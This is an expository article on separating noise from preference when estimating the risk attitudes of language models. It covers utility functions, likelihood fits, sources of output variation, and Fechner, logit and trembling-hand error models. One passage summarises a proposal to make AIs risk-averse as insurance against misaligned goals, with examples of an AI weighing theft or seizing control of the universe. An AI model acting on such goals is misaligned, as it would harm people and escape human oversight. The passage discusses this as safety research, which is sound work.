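# Separating noise from preference when estimating the risk attitudes of language model agents

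## What is a risk attitude, and why are a language model's choices noisy?

A risk attitude is the way an agent trades expected payoff against risk. Someone who takes $40 for certain over a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing gives up $10 of expected payoff to avoid the risk, and economists call that choice risk-averse. Economists have measured people's risk attitudes for decades, usually by offering a series of choices between lotteries, which are options that pay stated amounts with stated probabilities. More recently, researchers have given the same choices to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

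A language model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a researcher asks a model the identical question 100 times, offering a choice between a safe payment and a gamble, and it chooses the safe payment 70 times. Several explanations fit this result. The model may prefer the safe payment only weakly, so that small disturbances often change its answer. It may prefer the safe payment strongly but answer at random in 60 of the calls. It would then choose the safe payment in the other 40 calls and, by chance, in half of the random ones, which again makes 70. Or it may have no attitude to risk and tend to pick the first option listed, which happened to be the safe payment.

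Asking more questions helps separate these explanations. If the researcher raises the safe payment a little, a weak preference should produce more than 70 safe answers, while the other two explanations still predict 70. If the researcher swaps the order of the options, a pure lean towards the first option gives 30. But a real model can mix all of these, so any estimate of its risk attitude depends on an error specification, which is an assumption about how a fixed preference turns into choice probabilities. Noise also limits which models can be studied. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and dropped 25 of them before the main analysis, because those models lacked the quantitative skill or answered too inconsistently for a score to mean much.

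### Utility and certainty equivalents

Suppose an agent can choose between $8 for certain and a gamble with a 50-50 chance of $4 or $16. These two options form a menu. The gamble pays $10 on average, so an agent that cares only about the average takes it.

Expected utility theory describes agents that may care about more than the average payoff. The agent assigns a utility u(x) to each payoff x, multiplies each utility by that payoff's probability, adds the results for each option, and picks the option with the larger sum. If u is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral. If u flattens, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the agent is risk-averse and may prefer the 8.

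How much u has to flatten depends on its shape, and the commonest choice of shape is constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), or ln x when r = 1.

The single parameter r measures risk aversion, with r = 0 for risk neutrality. In the example, a CRRA agent is indifferent only at r = 1, where the utility of the sure payment is ln 8 and the expected utility of the gamble is ½ ln 4 + ½ ln 16, which is also ln 8. With k = 1−r, indifference at any other r would require 8^k = (4^k + 16^k)/2. Dividing both sides by 8^k gives 1 = (2^−k + 2^k)/2, but the right-hand side is greater than 1 unless k = 0, which means r = 1.

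An agent's certainty equivalent for a lottery is the guaranteed amount of money that it values exactly as much as the lottery. Expressing r as a certainty equivalent in dollars makes its size easier to judge.

| r | Certainty equivalent of a 50-50 chance of 4 or 16 | Choice when the alternative is a sure 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | gamble |
| 0.5 | 9 | gamble |
| 1 | 8 | indifferent |
| 2 | 6.4 | sure 8 |
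| 3 | 5.5 | sure 8 |

Both payoffs in the gamble are deliberately nonzero. When r is 1 or more, CRRA gives a payoff of zero a utility of minus infinity, so the agent would refuse any gamble that could pay nothing, however small the chance.

Under CRRA, multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the agent's preference unchanged, so an agent with r = 1 is also indifferent between a sure 800 and a 50-50 chance of 400 or 1,600. The main alternative, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), uses u(x) = −e^(−αx), and the preference is unchanged when the same sum is added to every payoff. One attraction of CARA is that the agent's existing wealth therefore doesn't affect its decision. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*: with α = 0.01 per dollar, a coin flip for $100 has a certainty equivalent of about $38, so the agent would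 choose the flip over $37 but not over $39. A CARA agent choosing between a sure 8 and a 50-50 chance of 4 or 16 is indifferent at α ≈ 0.12. If the payoffs are a hundred times larger, the indifference point falls to 0.0012.

Language models fit neither pattern very well across large changes in stakes. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, with expected values from $10 to $10 million. A CRRA agent should give up the same percentage of expected value to avoid the risk at every scale. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, did roughly that, staying close to risk-neutral throughout. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at $10 and about 15% at $10 million, which under CRRA corresponds to r rising from about 0.4 to a little over 1. CARA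 predicts too large an increase. An α large enough to make the agent give up 5% at $10 would make it value the $10 million gamble at barely more than its worst outcome of $5 million. An estimate of r or α therefore summarises behaviour over the stakes tested and may not hold at others.

Mikaelson and colleagues point out that an agent might turn down a gamble because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for a large sum, and that a single curvature parameter combines the two. Choices between lotteries alone will not distinguish them.

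### From choices to an estimate

To estimate r from a pile of answers, researchers mostly use maximum likelihood. For each candidate value they compute how probable the observed answers would be if that value were true, and they keep the value that makes the answers most probable. If the candidate implies a probability p_j of the safe choice in menu j, and the model chose safely in Y_j of n_j calls, then the quantity to maximise is

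log L = Σ_j [Y_j ln p_j + (n_j − Y_j) ln(1 − p_j)].

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fit a formula of this kind to closed commercial models. For 70 safe answers out of 100 on one menu, log L is −69.3 at p = 0.5, −63.2 at p = 0.6, and reaches its maximum of −61.1 at p = 0.7.

That settles p, but we can't yet infer r from it, because expected utility theory by itself hardly deals with choice probabilities. An agent with r = 2 takes the sure 8 every time, so the 30 gambles would have probability zero, and even one of them rules out r = 2. Mixed choices also rule out every other value except r = 1, where the agent is indifferent and may choose either option. Taken literally, the theory therefore implies that any agent that chooses both options on this menu has r = 1 exactly, whether it picks the safe option 51 times or 99.

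To account for noisy choices, researchers add a rule for error, usually with its own noise parameter. The standard rules place the error in the comparison of utilities, in the final choice or in the risk parameter. If a model chooses one option from a menu 70% of the time, that rate alone can't separate preference from noise, because a strong preference with a lot of noise fits as well as a weak preference with little. Separating the two requires choices from menus that differ, and the assumption that the error rule is roughly right.

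### Where the variation comes from

"Noise" covers several different things in a language model, and repeating an identical call exposes only some of them.

| Source of variation | Does it show up when a researcher repeats the identical call? |
|---|---|
| Random sampling of the answer | Yes, at any temperature above zero |
| Rounding on the hardware | Yes, usually slightly, even at temperature zero |
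| Different reasoning before the answer | Yes, if the model reasons before it answers |
| Malformed answers and refusals | Yes, as missing data |
| A change of model behind the same name | Only if the calls straddle the change |
| Wording of the question | No |
| Order and labels of the options | No |

Sampling is the most familiar source of noise. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a raw score, or token logit, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token using those probabilities. Temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose the model must answer with the single letter A or B. If it picks A in 70% of calls at temperature 1, the score for A exceeds the score for B by about 0.85. With the same scores, it picks A in 84% of calls at temperature 0.5 and in every call at temperature 0. The 70% figure therefore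 depends partly on the temperature setting. Researchers can't always control that setting. For example, Fish and colleagues left temperature at each provider's default because many recent models do not accept a value for it.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation. Computers round numbers as they calculate, the rounding depends on the order of the operations, and that order can depend on which other users' prompts the chip is processing at the same moment. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts 50 times on several small open models and tracked the token probabilities. Those near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 changed noticeably. This matters for risk questions because an agent that is nearly indifferent between two options gives them probabilities in that middle range. Small shifts can also accumulate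 over a long written answer. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, though both models are old and small, and a differently worded answer can still pick the same option. Researchers can remove this variation when they run the model on their own machines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that runs about a third slower but makes answers repeatable, even above temperature zero, by fixing a random seed for each request. However, a fixed seed only repeats the same random draw, so the repeated answer is no better evidence of a preference.

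Reasoning also adds randomness. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and each call produces a new chain. In one, the model may only compute the expected values, while in another it may focus on the chance of ending up with the worse payoff. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that some realistic scenarios give unstable results because the prompt doesn't specify whether the model should maximise a quantity or exercise restraint, so the model decides anew in each response. If they are right, the variation looks more like a preference that changes from call to call than a mistake in acting on a fixed one.

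Refusals and malformed answers are easy to overlook because researchers often drop them, as Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) do in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They are rare for most models but not for all. Buchanan and Foster found that Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two permitted labels, and Mikaelson and colleagues report very high refusal rates for Claude Opus 5.5. Dropping these answers is harmless only if they would have split between safe choices and gambles in the same proportion as the rest. If 100 calls yield 56 safe choices, 24 gambles and 20 refusals, the share of safe choices is 70% without the refusals, 76% if every refusal would have been a safe choice, and 56% if every one would have been a gamble.

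The model itself can also change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may put a new version behind an old name without announcing it, so a study that runs over several weeks could pool choices from two agents. Researchers usually guard against this by using a fixed version number.

That leaves wording and option order, which an identical call holds constant by definition. A researcher who repeats one prompt ten thousand times can measure the choice probability for that prompt superbly and learn nothing about whether a trivial rewrite would change it. Mikaelson and colleagues measured both kinds of variation. They offered four current models a 50% chance of 20 tokens (here a play currency) against sure amounts from 5 to 15, asking each question 50 times, and then varied the option order, the answer format, the presentation and the text of the prompt, with 68 rewritten versions in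 all. For Claude Opus 5 the certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens across repeats of the same prompt. Asking all the questions together instead of separately moved it by 1.46, and swapping the options moved it by 0.95. A standard deviation and a maximum difference are not the same statistic, so the exact ratio means little, but repeats alone would have missed most of the movement. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four. Its measures are spreads, though, so the larger figures mean the opposite.)

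For the other three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, nearly every figure was at or close to zero. The likely reason is that they compute the expected value of each option, which gives the same answer however the question is presented. Fish and colleagues likewise found that many models treat small-stakes lotteries as maths problems with a correct answer. Such models would presumably take the gamble over the sure 8 in every call. Differences between them appeared only at stakes of $1,000 or more.

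### What repeated calls offer that human subjects do not

Researchers developed error models for risky choice to fit human data, which are scarce. Fish and colleagues gave each human participant 33 lottery choices, laid out in three ordered lists so that people could mark where they switched from the gamble to the sure payment. People asked the same question 100 times would get tired and bored, and those who didn't quit would soon repeat an answer they remembered instead of choosing again.

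A language model does not have this problem if each call starts a fresh session, as Buchanan and Foster arranged. The calls are then separate draws from one distribution, and the standard error of the measured share is √(p(1−p)/n). At p = 0.7, this is 14 percentage points for 10 calls, 4.6 for 100 and less than half a point for 10,000. Studies commonly use ten calls. Ge and colleagues used ten and found that fifty made little difference to their overall conclusions, but they were averaging over many menus, and ten calls give little information about any one menu. Repeated calls are unnecessary for open models when the answer is a single token, because researchers can compute the probability directly from the token logits.

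The second difference is what the share means. Economists often pool people, as Ge and colleagues did when they treated their 360 human participants as one distribution of choices. If 70 of 100 people take the sure 8, perhaps 70 firmly prefer it and 30 firmly prefer the gamble, without anyone making an error. The usual reason for letting risk attitudes vary within a sample is that people differ, and this doesn't apply to a hundred calls to one fixed model. If the attitude does vary between calls, something inside the model has to produce the variation.

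### Who needs the number

People already delegate financial decisions to language models. Buchanan and Foster point to negotiation, lending and advice to households on saving. A user who asks a model to invest some savings rarely says how much risk is acceptable, so the choice depends on the model's default risk attitude. All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task were risk-averse, but their estimated coefficients differed by a factor of nearly four, so the same menu would lead to different portfolios depending on whose model the user picked. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, had two OpenAI models predict the lottery choices of survey participants in four cities. Using CRRA, they found the models more risk-averse than the participants.

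Across the 29 models that Fish and colleagues kept, lottery scores did not predict how risky the models' advice on real-life dilemmas was, but answers to a personality-style survey did. Risk attitudes estimated from lotteries are most useful for decisions with stated payoffs and probabilities.

Developers have begun to set risk attitudes as well as measure them. Buchanan and Foster trained a small open model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that AI companies should measure their models' current risk aversion and try to increase it, as insurance in case an AI turns out to have goals its makers did not intend. For example, an AI with CARA utility and α = 0.01 would rather have a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating than a 50% chance of controlling the universe. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*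 (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues trained models to be more risk-averse, and Dhoot and colleagues did so using a written description of the desired character. Both teams score a model by how often it picks the option that is best at α = 0.01.

Suppose a trained model picks that option 85 times in 100. Its α may be wrong, or its α may be right and its choices noisy. A developer who assumes that α is wrong and trains for more caution could make the model too risk averse. Forethought warns that too much risk aversion is also dangerous, because an AI with a much higher α would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success and forgo the 51% chance of $394.

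## How do Fechner, logit and trembling-hand models add error to a choice?

Whether the developer attributes those 15 unwanted choices in 100 to the wrong α or to noise depends on how they assume errors arise. Economists have mostly used two kinds of model, and the November 1994 issue of *Econometrica* carried a paper built on each. Fechner models add error to the comparison of utilities, so an agent errs most often when the options are nearly equal. Trembling-hand models add error to the final choice, so the error rate stays the same however much better one option is.

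### Errors in comparing utilities

Gustav Fechner, a German physicist who helped found experimental psychology, published his work on the measurement of sensation in 1860. A person who lifts two weights and says which is heavier is almost always right if the weights differ a lot, and barely better than chance if they are nearly equal. The Fechner model of risky choice replaces the weights with utilities:

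P(A) = F((U(A) − U(B))/s)

U(A) and U(B) are the expected utilities of the two options. F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the utilities are equal, and s is the noise scale. The agent chooses the option with the higher expected utility more than half the time, and does so more often when the difference in utility is larger relative to s.

Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, used this approach to compare expected utility with rival theories. They asked 80 people to choose between two lotteries in each of 100 menus, then repeated the menus several days later with left and right swapped. In their model, the agent adds a random error to the utility difference and chooses the left lottery if the total is above zero. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, describe this random error as a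 measurement error. If the error follows a normal distribution, F is the cumulative normal curve and the model is a probit.

The logit model uses a logistic curve instead:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))/s))

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that each option has a positive strength v and that people choose A with probability v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)). Setting v = exp(U/s) gives the logit. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, points out that the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury instead set v = U^(1/s) in their study of risk aversion, so their model compares the logarithms of the utilities. That version needs positive utilities, and CRRA utilities are negative when r is above 1. The term "Luce error" may refer to either formula, so a paper's noise scale is hard to interpret without the equation.

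The other route comes from the economist Daniel McFadden, who says in Access Magazine that he drew on work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. Here the agent always picks the option with the higher utility, but each utility includes a random shock. The agent values A at U(A) + s·ε_A and B at U(B) + s·ε_B, where ε_A and ε_B are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with cumulative probability G(x) = exp(−exp(−x)).

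Write d for (U(A) − U(B))/s. The agent chooses A whenever ε_B is less than ε_A + d. If ε_A happens to equal x, this has probability G(x + d). To get the overall probability, average over every possible x, weighting each by the Gumbel density exp(−x)·exp(−exp(−x)):

P(A) = ∫ exp(−exp(−x − d)) · exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)) dx

The two double exponentials combine into exp(−exp(−x)·(1 + exp(−d))). Substituting t = exp(−x), which runs from 0 to infinity, leaves an easy integral:

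P(A) = ∫ exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) dt = 1/(1 + exp(−d))

This is the logit formula. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, note that independent and identically distributed shocks from any other distribution also give a Fechner model. Only the shape of F changes. Language models use the same formula to turn token logits into probabilities, with temperature in place of s, but a token logit is not a utility.

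Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *Judging statistical models of individual decision making under risk*, describe two interpretations of the shock that fit any data equally well. The shock may be a mistake by the agent, or it may be something the agent knows and the researcher doesn't, such as a heavy bag that leads a commuter who usually takes the bus to drive one morning. The second interpretation makes little sense for identical calls to one fixed language model, because the agent's circumstances are the same in every call.

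The choice between probit and logit rarely matters much. If the normal curve has a standard deviation about 1.7 times the logistic s, the two curves never differ by more than a percentage point. Drichoutis and Lusk fitted both to the lottery choices of Greek students, and their estimates of r all fell between 0.64 and 0.68. The results differed substantially only when they let some choices follow expected utility and others follow rank-dependent utility, a theory in which the agent also distorts the probabilities. The estimated share of choices following expected utility was then about 14% with the normal curve and about 85% with the logistic curve. Estimates from more flexible theories of preference can depend more on small details of the error.

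The probit curve also has thinner tails than the logit curve. Where the logit predicts one error in a thousand choices, the matching probit predicts about one in 40,000, so a single blatant mistake distorts a probit fit even more than a logit fit.

### What the noise scale means

We can't interpret a value of s until we fix the utility function. Expected utility theory uses utilities only to rank options, and the ranking stays the same if we add a constant to every utility or multiply them all by a positive number. If we multiply s and all the utilities by 10, every choice probability stays the same.

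A shared noise scale s does not mean that two agents with different risk attitudes are equally noisy. Under CRRA utility, it can even lead the more risk-averse agent to choose the gamble more often, as Sung and Wincelberg discuss. Some researchers leave out the division by 1−r in CRRA utility when r is below 1, and Wilcox shows that this is equivalent to giving each agent a different amount of noise, depending on its r. The unit of money matters too. Suppose two agents, one with r = 0 and one with r = 2, have the same s when payoffs are in dollars. If the researcher rewrites the payoffs in cents, the first agent's utilities grow a hundredfold and the second agent's shrink a hundredfold. To predict the same choices as before, their noise scales must now differ by a factor of 10,000.

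Reporting how s affects choices is more informative. For example, an agent with r = 2 values a 50-50 chance of $4 or $16 at $6.40. If s = 0.0142, the agent chooses a sure $6.40 over the gamble half the time and a sure $8 about 90% of the time. If s were ten times larger, it would choose the sure $8 only about 55% of the time.

### Separating curvature from noise

Suppose a language model chooses a sure $8 over the same gamble in 70 calls out of 100. In a logit model, all of these agents produce exactly that result:

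| r | Utility advantage of the sure $8 | Noise scale that gives 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0429 | 0.0506 |
| 2 | 0.0313 | 0.0369 |
| 3 | 0.0088 | 0.0104 |

Only new menus can shorten this list. If every sure payment is so generous that the agent always takes it, the data only show that r is above some value. The most useful menus have sure amounts on both sides of the agent's indifference point. The sure amount that the agent chooses half the time is its certainty equivalent, which gives r regardless of s or the exact shape of F. How quickly the share of sure choices rises around that amount then gives s.

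Suppose an agent chooses between a gamble with equal chances of $4 and $16 and a sure payment of $6, $7 or $8. Over ten calls at each amount, it takes the sure payment 3, 7 and 9 times, respectively. With risk aversion r = 2, the utility of a payoff x is −1/x, so the gamble's expected utility is ½(−1/4) + ½(−1/16) = −0.1563. The sure $6 has a utility of −0.1667, which is 0.0104 lower. Dividing this difference by a noise scale of s = 0.0142 gives −0.73, and the logit formula then gives a 32% chance of choosing the sure payment. The three sure choices and seven gambles at $6 therefore add 3 ln 0.32 + 7 ln 0.68, or about −6.12, to the log-likelihood.

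| Sure payment | Its utility advantage | Predicted share | Observed share | Contribution to log L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | −0.0104 | 32% | 30% | −6.12 |
| $7 | 0.0134 | 72% | 70% | −6.12 |
| $8 | 0.0313 | 90% | 90% | −3.25 |

The total is −15.49. This is an excellent fit, because even predicting the observed shares exactly would score only −15.47, the highest score possible. The best value of r is about 1.95. With r = 3, the best possible s gives −17.76, which makes the data about a tenth as probable. With r = 1, the best possible s gives −20.60, hardly better than the −20.79 from treating every choice as a coin toss. An agent with r = 1 would never prefer a sure $7 to this gamble, so the model can fit seven such choices only by adding a lot of noise.

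Thirty choices still leave a wide range of plausible values, and even 100 can be too few. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox simulated people in Orme and Hey's experiment, estimated each one's parameters from 100 choices, and used them to predict 50 choices involving different payoffs. With the true choice probabilities, he could have explained 60 or 70% of the differences between people in how often they chose safely. With the estimates, he typically explained barely 10%, even when he used the correct model. Each person's raw share of safe choices in the first 100 menus predicted these differences better than the estimates did. Someone testing a language model can avoid this problem by making thousands of calls, as long as the calls cover enough different menus.

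### Errors in the final choice

In the trembling-hand model, the agent follows its preference with probability 1 − w and otherwise flips a coin:

P(A) = 1 − w/2 if U(A) > U(B), and w/2 if U(A) < U(B)

The name "trembling hand" comes from game theory, where a player's hand may slip and make an unintended move. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, used such a model to compare theories across 23 data sets. Researchers had often judged a theory by counting the answers that fitted it, without checking whether the other answers followed a pattern. Camerer and Harless assumed a constant error rate, which let them calculate the probability of all the answers under each theory. They define the error rate as the chance of a wrong choice, which is w/2 because a random answer picks the preferred option half the time. A language model that answers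 at random in 60 calls out of 100 has w = 0.6 but an error rate of 30%.

Carbone and Hey show that fitting the trembling-hand model means finding the preference that gets the fewest choices wrong, no matter how close the agent was to indifference in each. In the example with three sure payments, the best-fitting preference ranks the gamble above $6 but below $7 and $8. Seven of the 30 choices are then errors, which gives w = 0.47 and a log-likelihood of −16.30. Every r between 1.57 and 2.36 implies this ranking, so all of them fit equally well. More calls on the same three menus would not narrow this range, but new menus, such as one with a sure $6.50, would.

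The logit model gives a single value of r from the same menus because it assumes that errors become rarer at a particular rate as the utility difference grows. If that assumption is wrong, the single value is more precise than the choices justify.

The two fitted models make fairly similar predictions for the menus used to fit them, but very different predictions for other menus. The last column of this table shows the logit model with a tremble rate of 10% added.

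| Sure payment | Logit, s = 0.0142 | Trembling hand, w = 0.47 | Logit with w = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 4% | 23% | 9% |
| $6 | 32% | 23% | 34% |
| $7 | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| $8 | 90% | 77% | 86% |
| $10 | 98% | 77% | 93% |
| $17 | 99.9% | 77% | 95% |

A sure $17 is more than either payoff of the gamble, so the gamble is dominated and anyone who prefers more money to less should reject it. The trembling-hand model still predicts that the agent will take the gamble in 23% of calls, which is plausible only for a very careless agent.

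Fechner models can also mispredict choices involving dominated options. Compare a 50-50 chance of $4 or $16 with a 50-50 chance of $4 or $16.01. The utilities are almost identical, so a Fechner model predicts nearly a coin flip, but most people would notice the extra cent and choose the second gamble. In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) gave people the same decision problems twice and found that Orme and Hey's model predicted more dominated choices than people made, while Camerer and Harless's model performed poorly in general. Neither model suits everyone, since Carbone and Hey found that each fitted many of Orme and Hey's 80 subjects better than the other did.

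### Why researchers combine the two

An agent may have both kinds of error. It may hesitate between options that are nearly equal and occasionally answer without paying attention to either. Wilcox writes the combination as a weighted average of a considered choice and a coin flip. If the considered choice is a logit, the formula is:

P(A) = (1 − w)/(1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))/s)) + w/2

Suppose a risk-neutral language model chooses between the $4-or-$16 gamble, worth $10 on average, and one of ten sure payments: $3, $5, $7, $8, $9, $11, $12, $13, $15 or $17. We present each menu 20 times, for 200 calls in all. The model is risk-neutral, so we can measure utility in dollars, and the two options in a menu differ by $1, $2, $3, $5 or $7. If the model makes only one mistake, on a menu where the difference is $1, a logit fit with r held at zero gives s = 0.27.

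Suppose one of the other answers changes, and the model once takes a sure $3 over a gamble that pays at least $4. At s = 0.27, a mistake of this size should happen about once in 200 billion calls. Refitting doubles s to 0.55, which makes the mistake less improbable but also affects every other menu. The predicted error rate at a difference of $1 rises from about 2% to 14%. Over the 200 calls, the fitted model now predicts between six and seven mistakes, when there were only two.

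Adding a tremble term fixes this. The combined model has s of about 0.25 and w of about 1.2%, so it keeps the other choices sharp and treats the strange answer as an occasional lapse. It has one extra parameter, but its log-likelihood is about 11 points higher, meaning the data are roughly 60,000 times as probable under it.

The example holds r fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. When researchers estimate r as well, a blatant mistake can also shift that estimate, because a different r may make the mistake look smaller.

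### Using dominance questions to measure trembles

If all the menus are close to indifference, w and s are hard to tell apart, because both push the choice shares towards a half. A question with a dominated option separates them if the gap between the options is large compared with s. The Fechner part of the model then predicts almost no errors, so nearly all the mistakes must be trembles. Since a tremble picks the dominated option only half the time, w is twice the share of dominated choices. If an agent chooses the dominated option in 4 calls out of 200, w is about 4%. If it never does so in 200 calls, the share is probably below 1.5% and w below 3%. This doesn't require knowing r, because agents with any risk attitude prefer the dominant option.

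Moffatt and Peters (2001), in *Testing for the presence of a tremble in economic experiments*, describe formal tests of whether w is above zero. They define a tremble as a decision made completely at random, without regard to the explanatory variables, which here are the payoffs and probabilities. A wrong answer to a dominance question doesn't always meet this strict definition. Drichoutis and Lusk ended each list of choices with a dominance question, in which one option paid more than the other for certain, and dropped the 16 of their 100 students who failed it. Dropping them makes sense if they had misunderstood the whole task, but a student who slipped once could still have given good answers elsewhere. Repeating the question would show which it was, because an agent that has misunderstood should keep failing, while one that trembles should usually pass.

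Dominance questions, however, may be too easy. A language model that recognises that $17 beats any outcome of the gamble may answer them correctly every time but still answer carelessly when it has to weigh a risk. In that case, the estimate of w from the dominance questions is too low for the rest of the data. Menus with a large utility difference but no dominated option, such as a sure $5 against the gamble for a risk-neutral agent, help to check this.

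### Trembles in language models

Refusals and malformed answers resemble trembles if they occur at the same rate whatever the payoffs. But the trembling-hand formula assumes that every tremble ends in a choice, and a refusal doesn't, so the effect of these replies depends on how the researcher's code handles them. If 10% of replies are unusable and the code drops them, the remaining choices contain no extra trembles. Assigning each one to A or B at random creates a tremble rate of 10%, and recording the first option by default creates a bias towards that option that the language model may not have. It is better to count unusable replies as a third outcome and check whether they become more common at higher stakes, which would mean they aren't trembles.

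Mistakes in reasoning can look like either kind of error. A language model that computes expected values may make a small rounding mistake, which changes its answer only when the options are close in value, much as in a Fechner model. It may also misread a probability or swap the options' labels at the end, and so can choose a much worse option. Carbone and Hey argue that people's errors depend on how they reach a decision, and the same is probably true of language models.

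A habit of answering "A" is a lopsided tremble. The usual formula assumes that an agent that trembles is equally likely to pick either option, and Orme and Hey's normal error with a mean of zero likewise assumes no lean to the left or right. To allow for the habit, let a be the probability of answering A during a tremble:

P(A) = (1 − w)·P*(A) + w·a

P*(A) is the probability that the agent chooses A when it doesn't tremble, and a is the probability that it chooses A when it does. The usual model has a = ½, and an agent that always answers "A" when it trembles has a = 1.

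Wilcox points out that symmetric trembles never change which option the agent chooses more often. Lopsided trembles can change this. Suppose a language model chooses the sure payment 40% of the time when it considers the options, but answers "A" without considering them in 40% of calls. If the sure payment is always option A, the model picks it in 0.6 × 40% + 40% = 64% of calls and looks risk-averse. If the sure payment is always option B, the figure falls to 24%. Using each order for half of the calls gives 44%, which matches the symmetric formula for w = 0.4. Balancing the order therefore makes the symmetric model correct, but only for the average of the two orders. A researcher predicting the answer to a particular prompt still needs to know a.

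Asking dominance questions in both orders lets us estimate w and a separately. The agent picks the dominated option with probability w·a when it is labelled A and w·(1 − a) when it is labelled B, so the two shares add up to w. If the shares are 9% and 1%, then w is 10% and a is 90%.

The label may affect choices in ordinary menus but not in dominance questions. A small bonus for option A, added to the utility difference inside the logit formula, can explain this pattern, but a lopsided tremble can't. A bonus equal to s raises the chance of choosing A from 50% to 73% when the agent is otherwise indifferent. When A is so much better that the agent picks it 99.3% of the time, the same bonus raises the chance only to 99.8%.

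## Why can a more risk-averse agent look less risk-averse under CRRA utility with logit noise?

Economists call a choice model monotone if a higher r never lowers the predicted probability of choosing the safer option. The trembling-hand model is monotone if all agents share a tremble rate, but the logit model with CRRA utility is not, even if all agents share a noise scale. The logit model can therefore predict that the more risk-averse of two language models will choose the safer option less often.

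The choice between a sure $8 and a 50-50 chance of $4 or $16 shows the problem. The last two columns of this table give the logit model's predictions for a large and a small noise scale.

| r | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Utility advantage of the sure $8 | Sure $8 chosen, s = 1 | Sure $8 chosen, s = 0.0142 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | −2 | 11.9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | $9 | −0.343 | 41.5% | 0% |
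| 1 | $8 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | $7.11 | 0.0429 | 51.1% | 95% |
| 2 | $6.40 | 0.0313 | 50.8% | 90% |
| 3 | $5.49 | 0.0088 | 50.2% | 65% |

With s = 1, the share of safe choices peaks at 51.1% near r = 1.49 and then falls back towards 50%. The fall is small only because s = 1 adds so much noise. With s = 0.0142, the agent with r = 1.5 takes the sure $8 in 95% of calls, while the agent with r = 3 takes it in only 65%. Someone who looked only at those shares would conclude that the second agent is less risk-averse, even though its r is higher.

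### Why the utility gap shrinks

The agent with r = 3 dislikes the gamble more than the agent with r = 2. Taking the gamble instead of the sure $8 is as bad for it as losing $2.51, compared with $1.60 for the other agent. But the logit formula compares utilities, and under CRRA an extra dollar on top of $8 adds roughly 8^−r to utility, which is 1/64 at r = 2 and 1/512 at r = 3. Moving from r = 2 to r = 3 increases the loss in dollars by a little over half but cuts the utility of a dollar to about one-eighth, so the utility gap gets smaller.

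As r rises further, every utility in the menu approaches zero, so the model predicts close to a coin flip, whatever the options are. With s = 1 and r = 2, it predicts that the agent will take a sure $4 over a sure $16 in 45% of calls.

The unit of money matters here too. If the researcher records payoffs in hundreds of dollars, the menu becomes 0.08 against 0.04 or 0.16. When amounts are below 1, the utility of an extra unit rises with r. With s = 1, the predicted share of safe choices now rises with r, from 50% at r = 1 to 61% at r = 1.5 and 96% at r = 2. But a choice between $800 and a gamble on $400 or $1,600 is now 8 against 4 or 16, which gives the same predictions as the table above, so changing the unit only changes the stakes at which the problem starts.

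### Two values of r for one choice share

Because the predicted share of safe choices rises and then falls as r increases, one share can fit two values of r. With the sure payment raised to $10, the gamble's average payoff, and s still at 1, the model predicts 50% safe choices at r = 0, a peak of 58.1% at about r = 0.46, and 51.4% at r = 2. A share of 55.6% fits both r = 1 and r ≈ 0.17, even though these are quite different attitudes. The first agent values the gamble at $8 and the second at $9.67. This is an identification failure, so ten thousand more calls on this menu would make the estimated share more precise without showing which agent we have.

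A second menu that offers a sure $9 can separate the two agents. Whatever the value of s, the agent with r = 1 should usually take the $9 and the agent with r ≈ 0.17 should usually gamble. With s = 1, they should take the $9 in 53% and 39% of calls, respectively, a difference that a few hundred calls can detect.

Other menus help much less when r and s are both large. With s = 1, agents with r = 2 and r = 3 choose the sure $8 at rates that differ by about half a percentage point, so it would take about 32,000 calls for the gap to reach two standard errors. Even when the choice is between a sure $16 and a sure $4, they take the $16 only 54.7% and 50.7% of the time, respectively. That question is still useful because an agent that nearly always takes the $16 can't have r = 2 and s = 1, which rules out the combination of strong risk aversion and very noisy choice.

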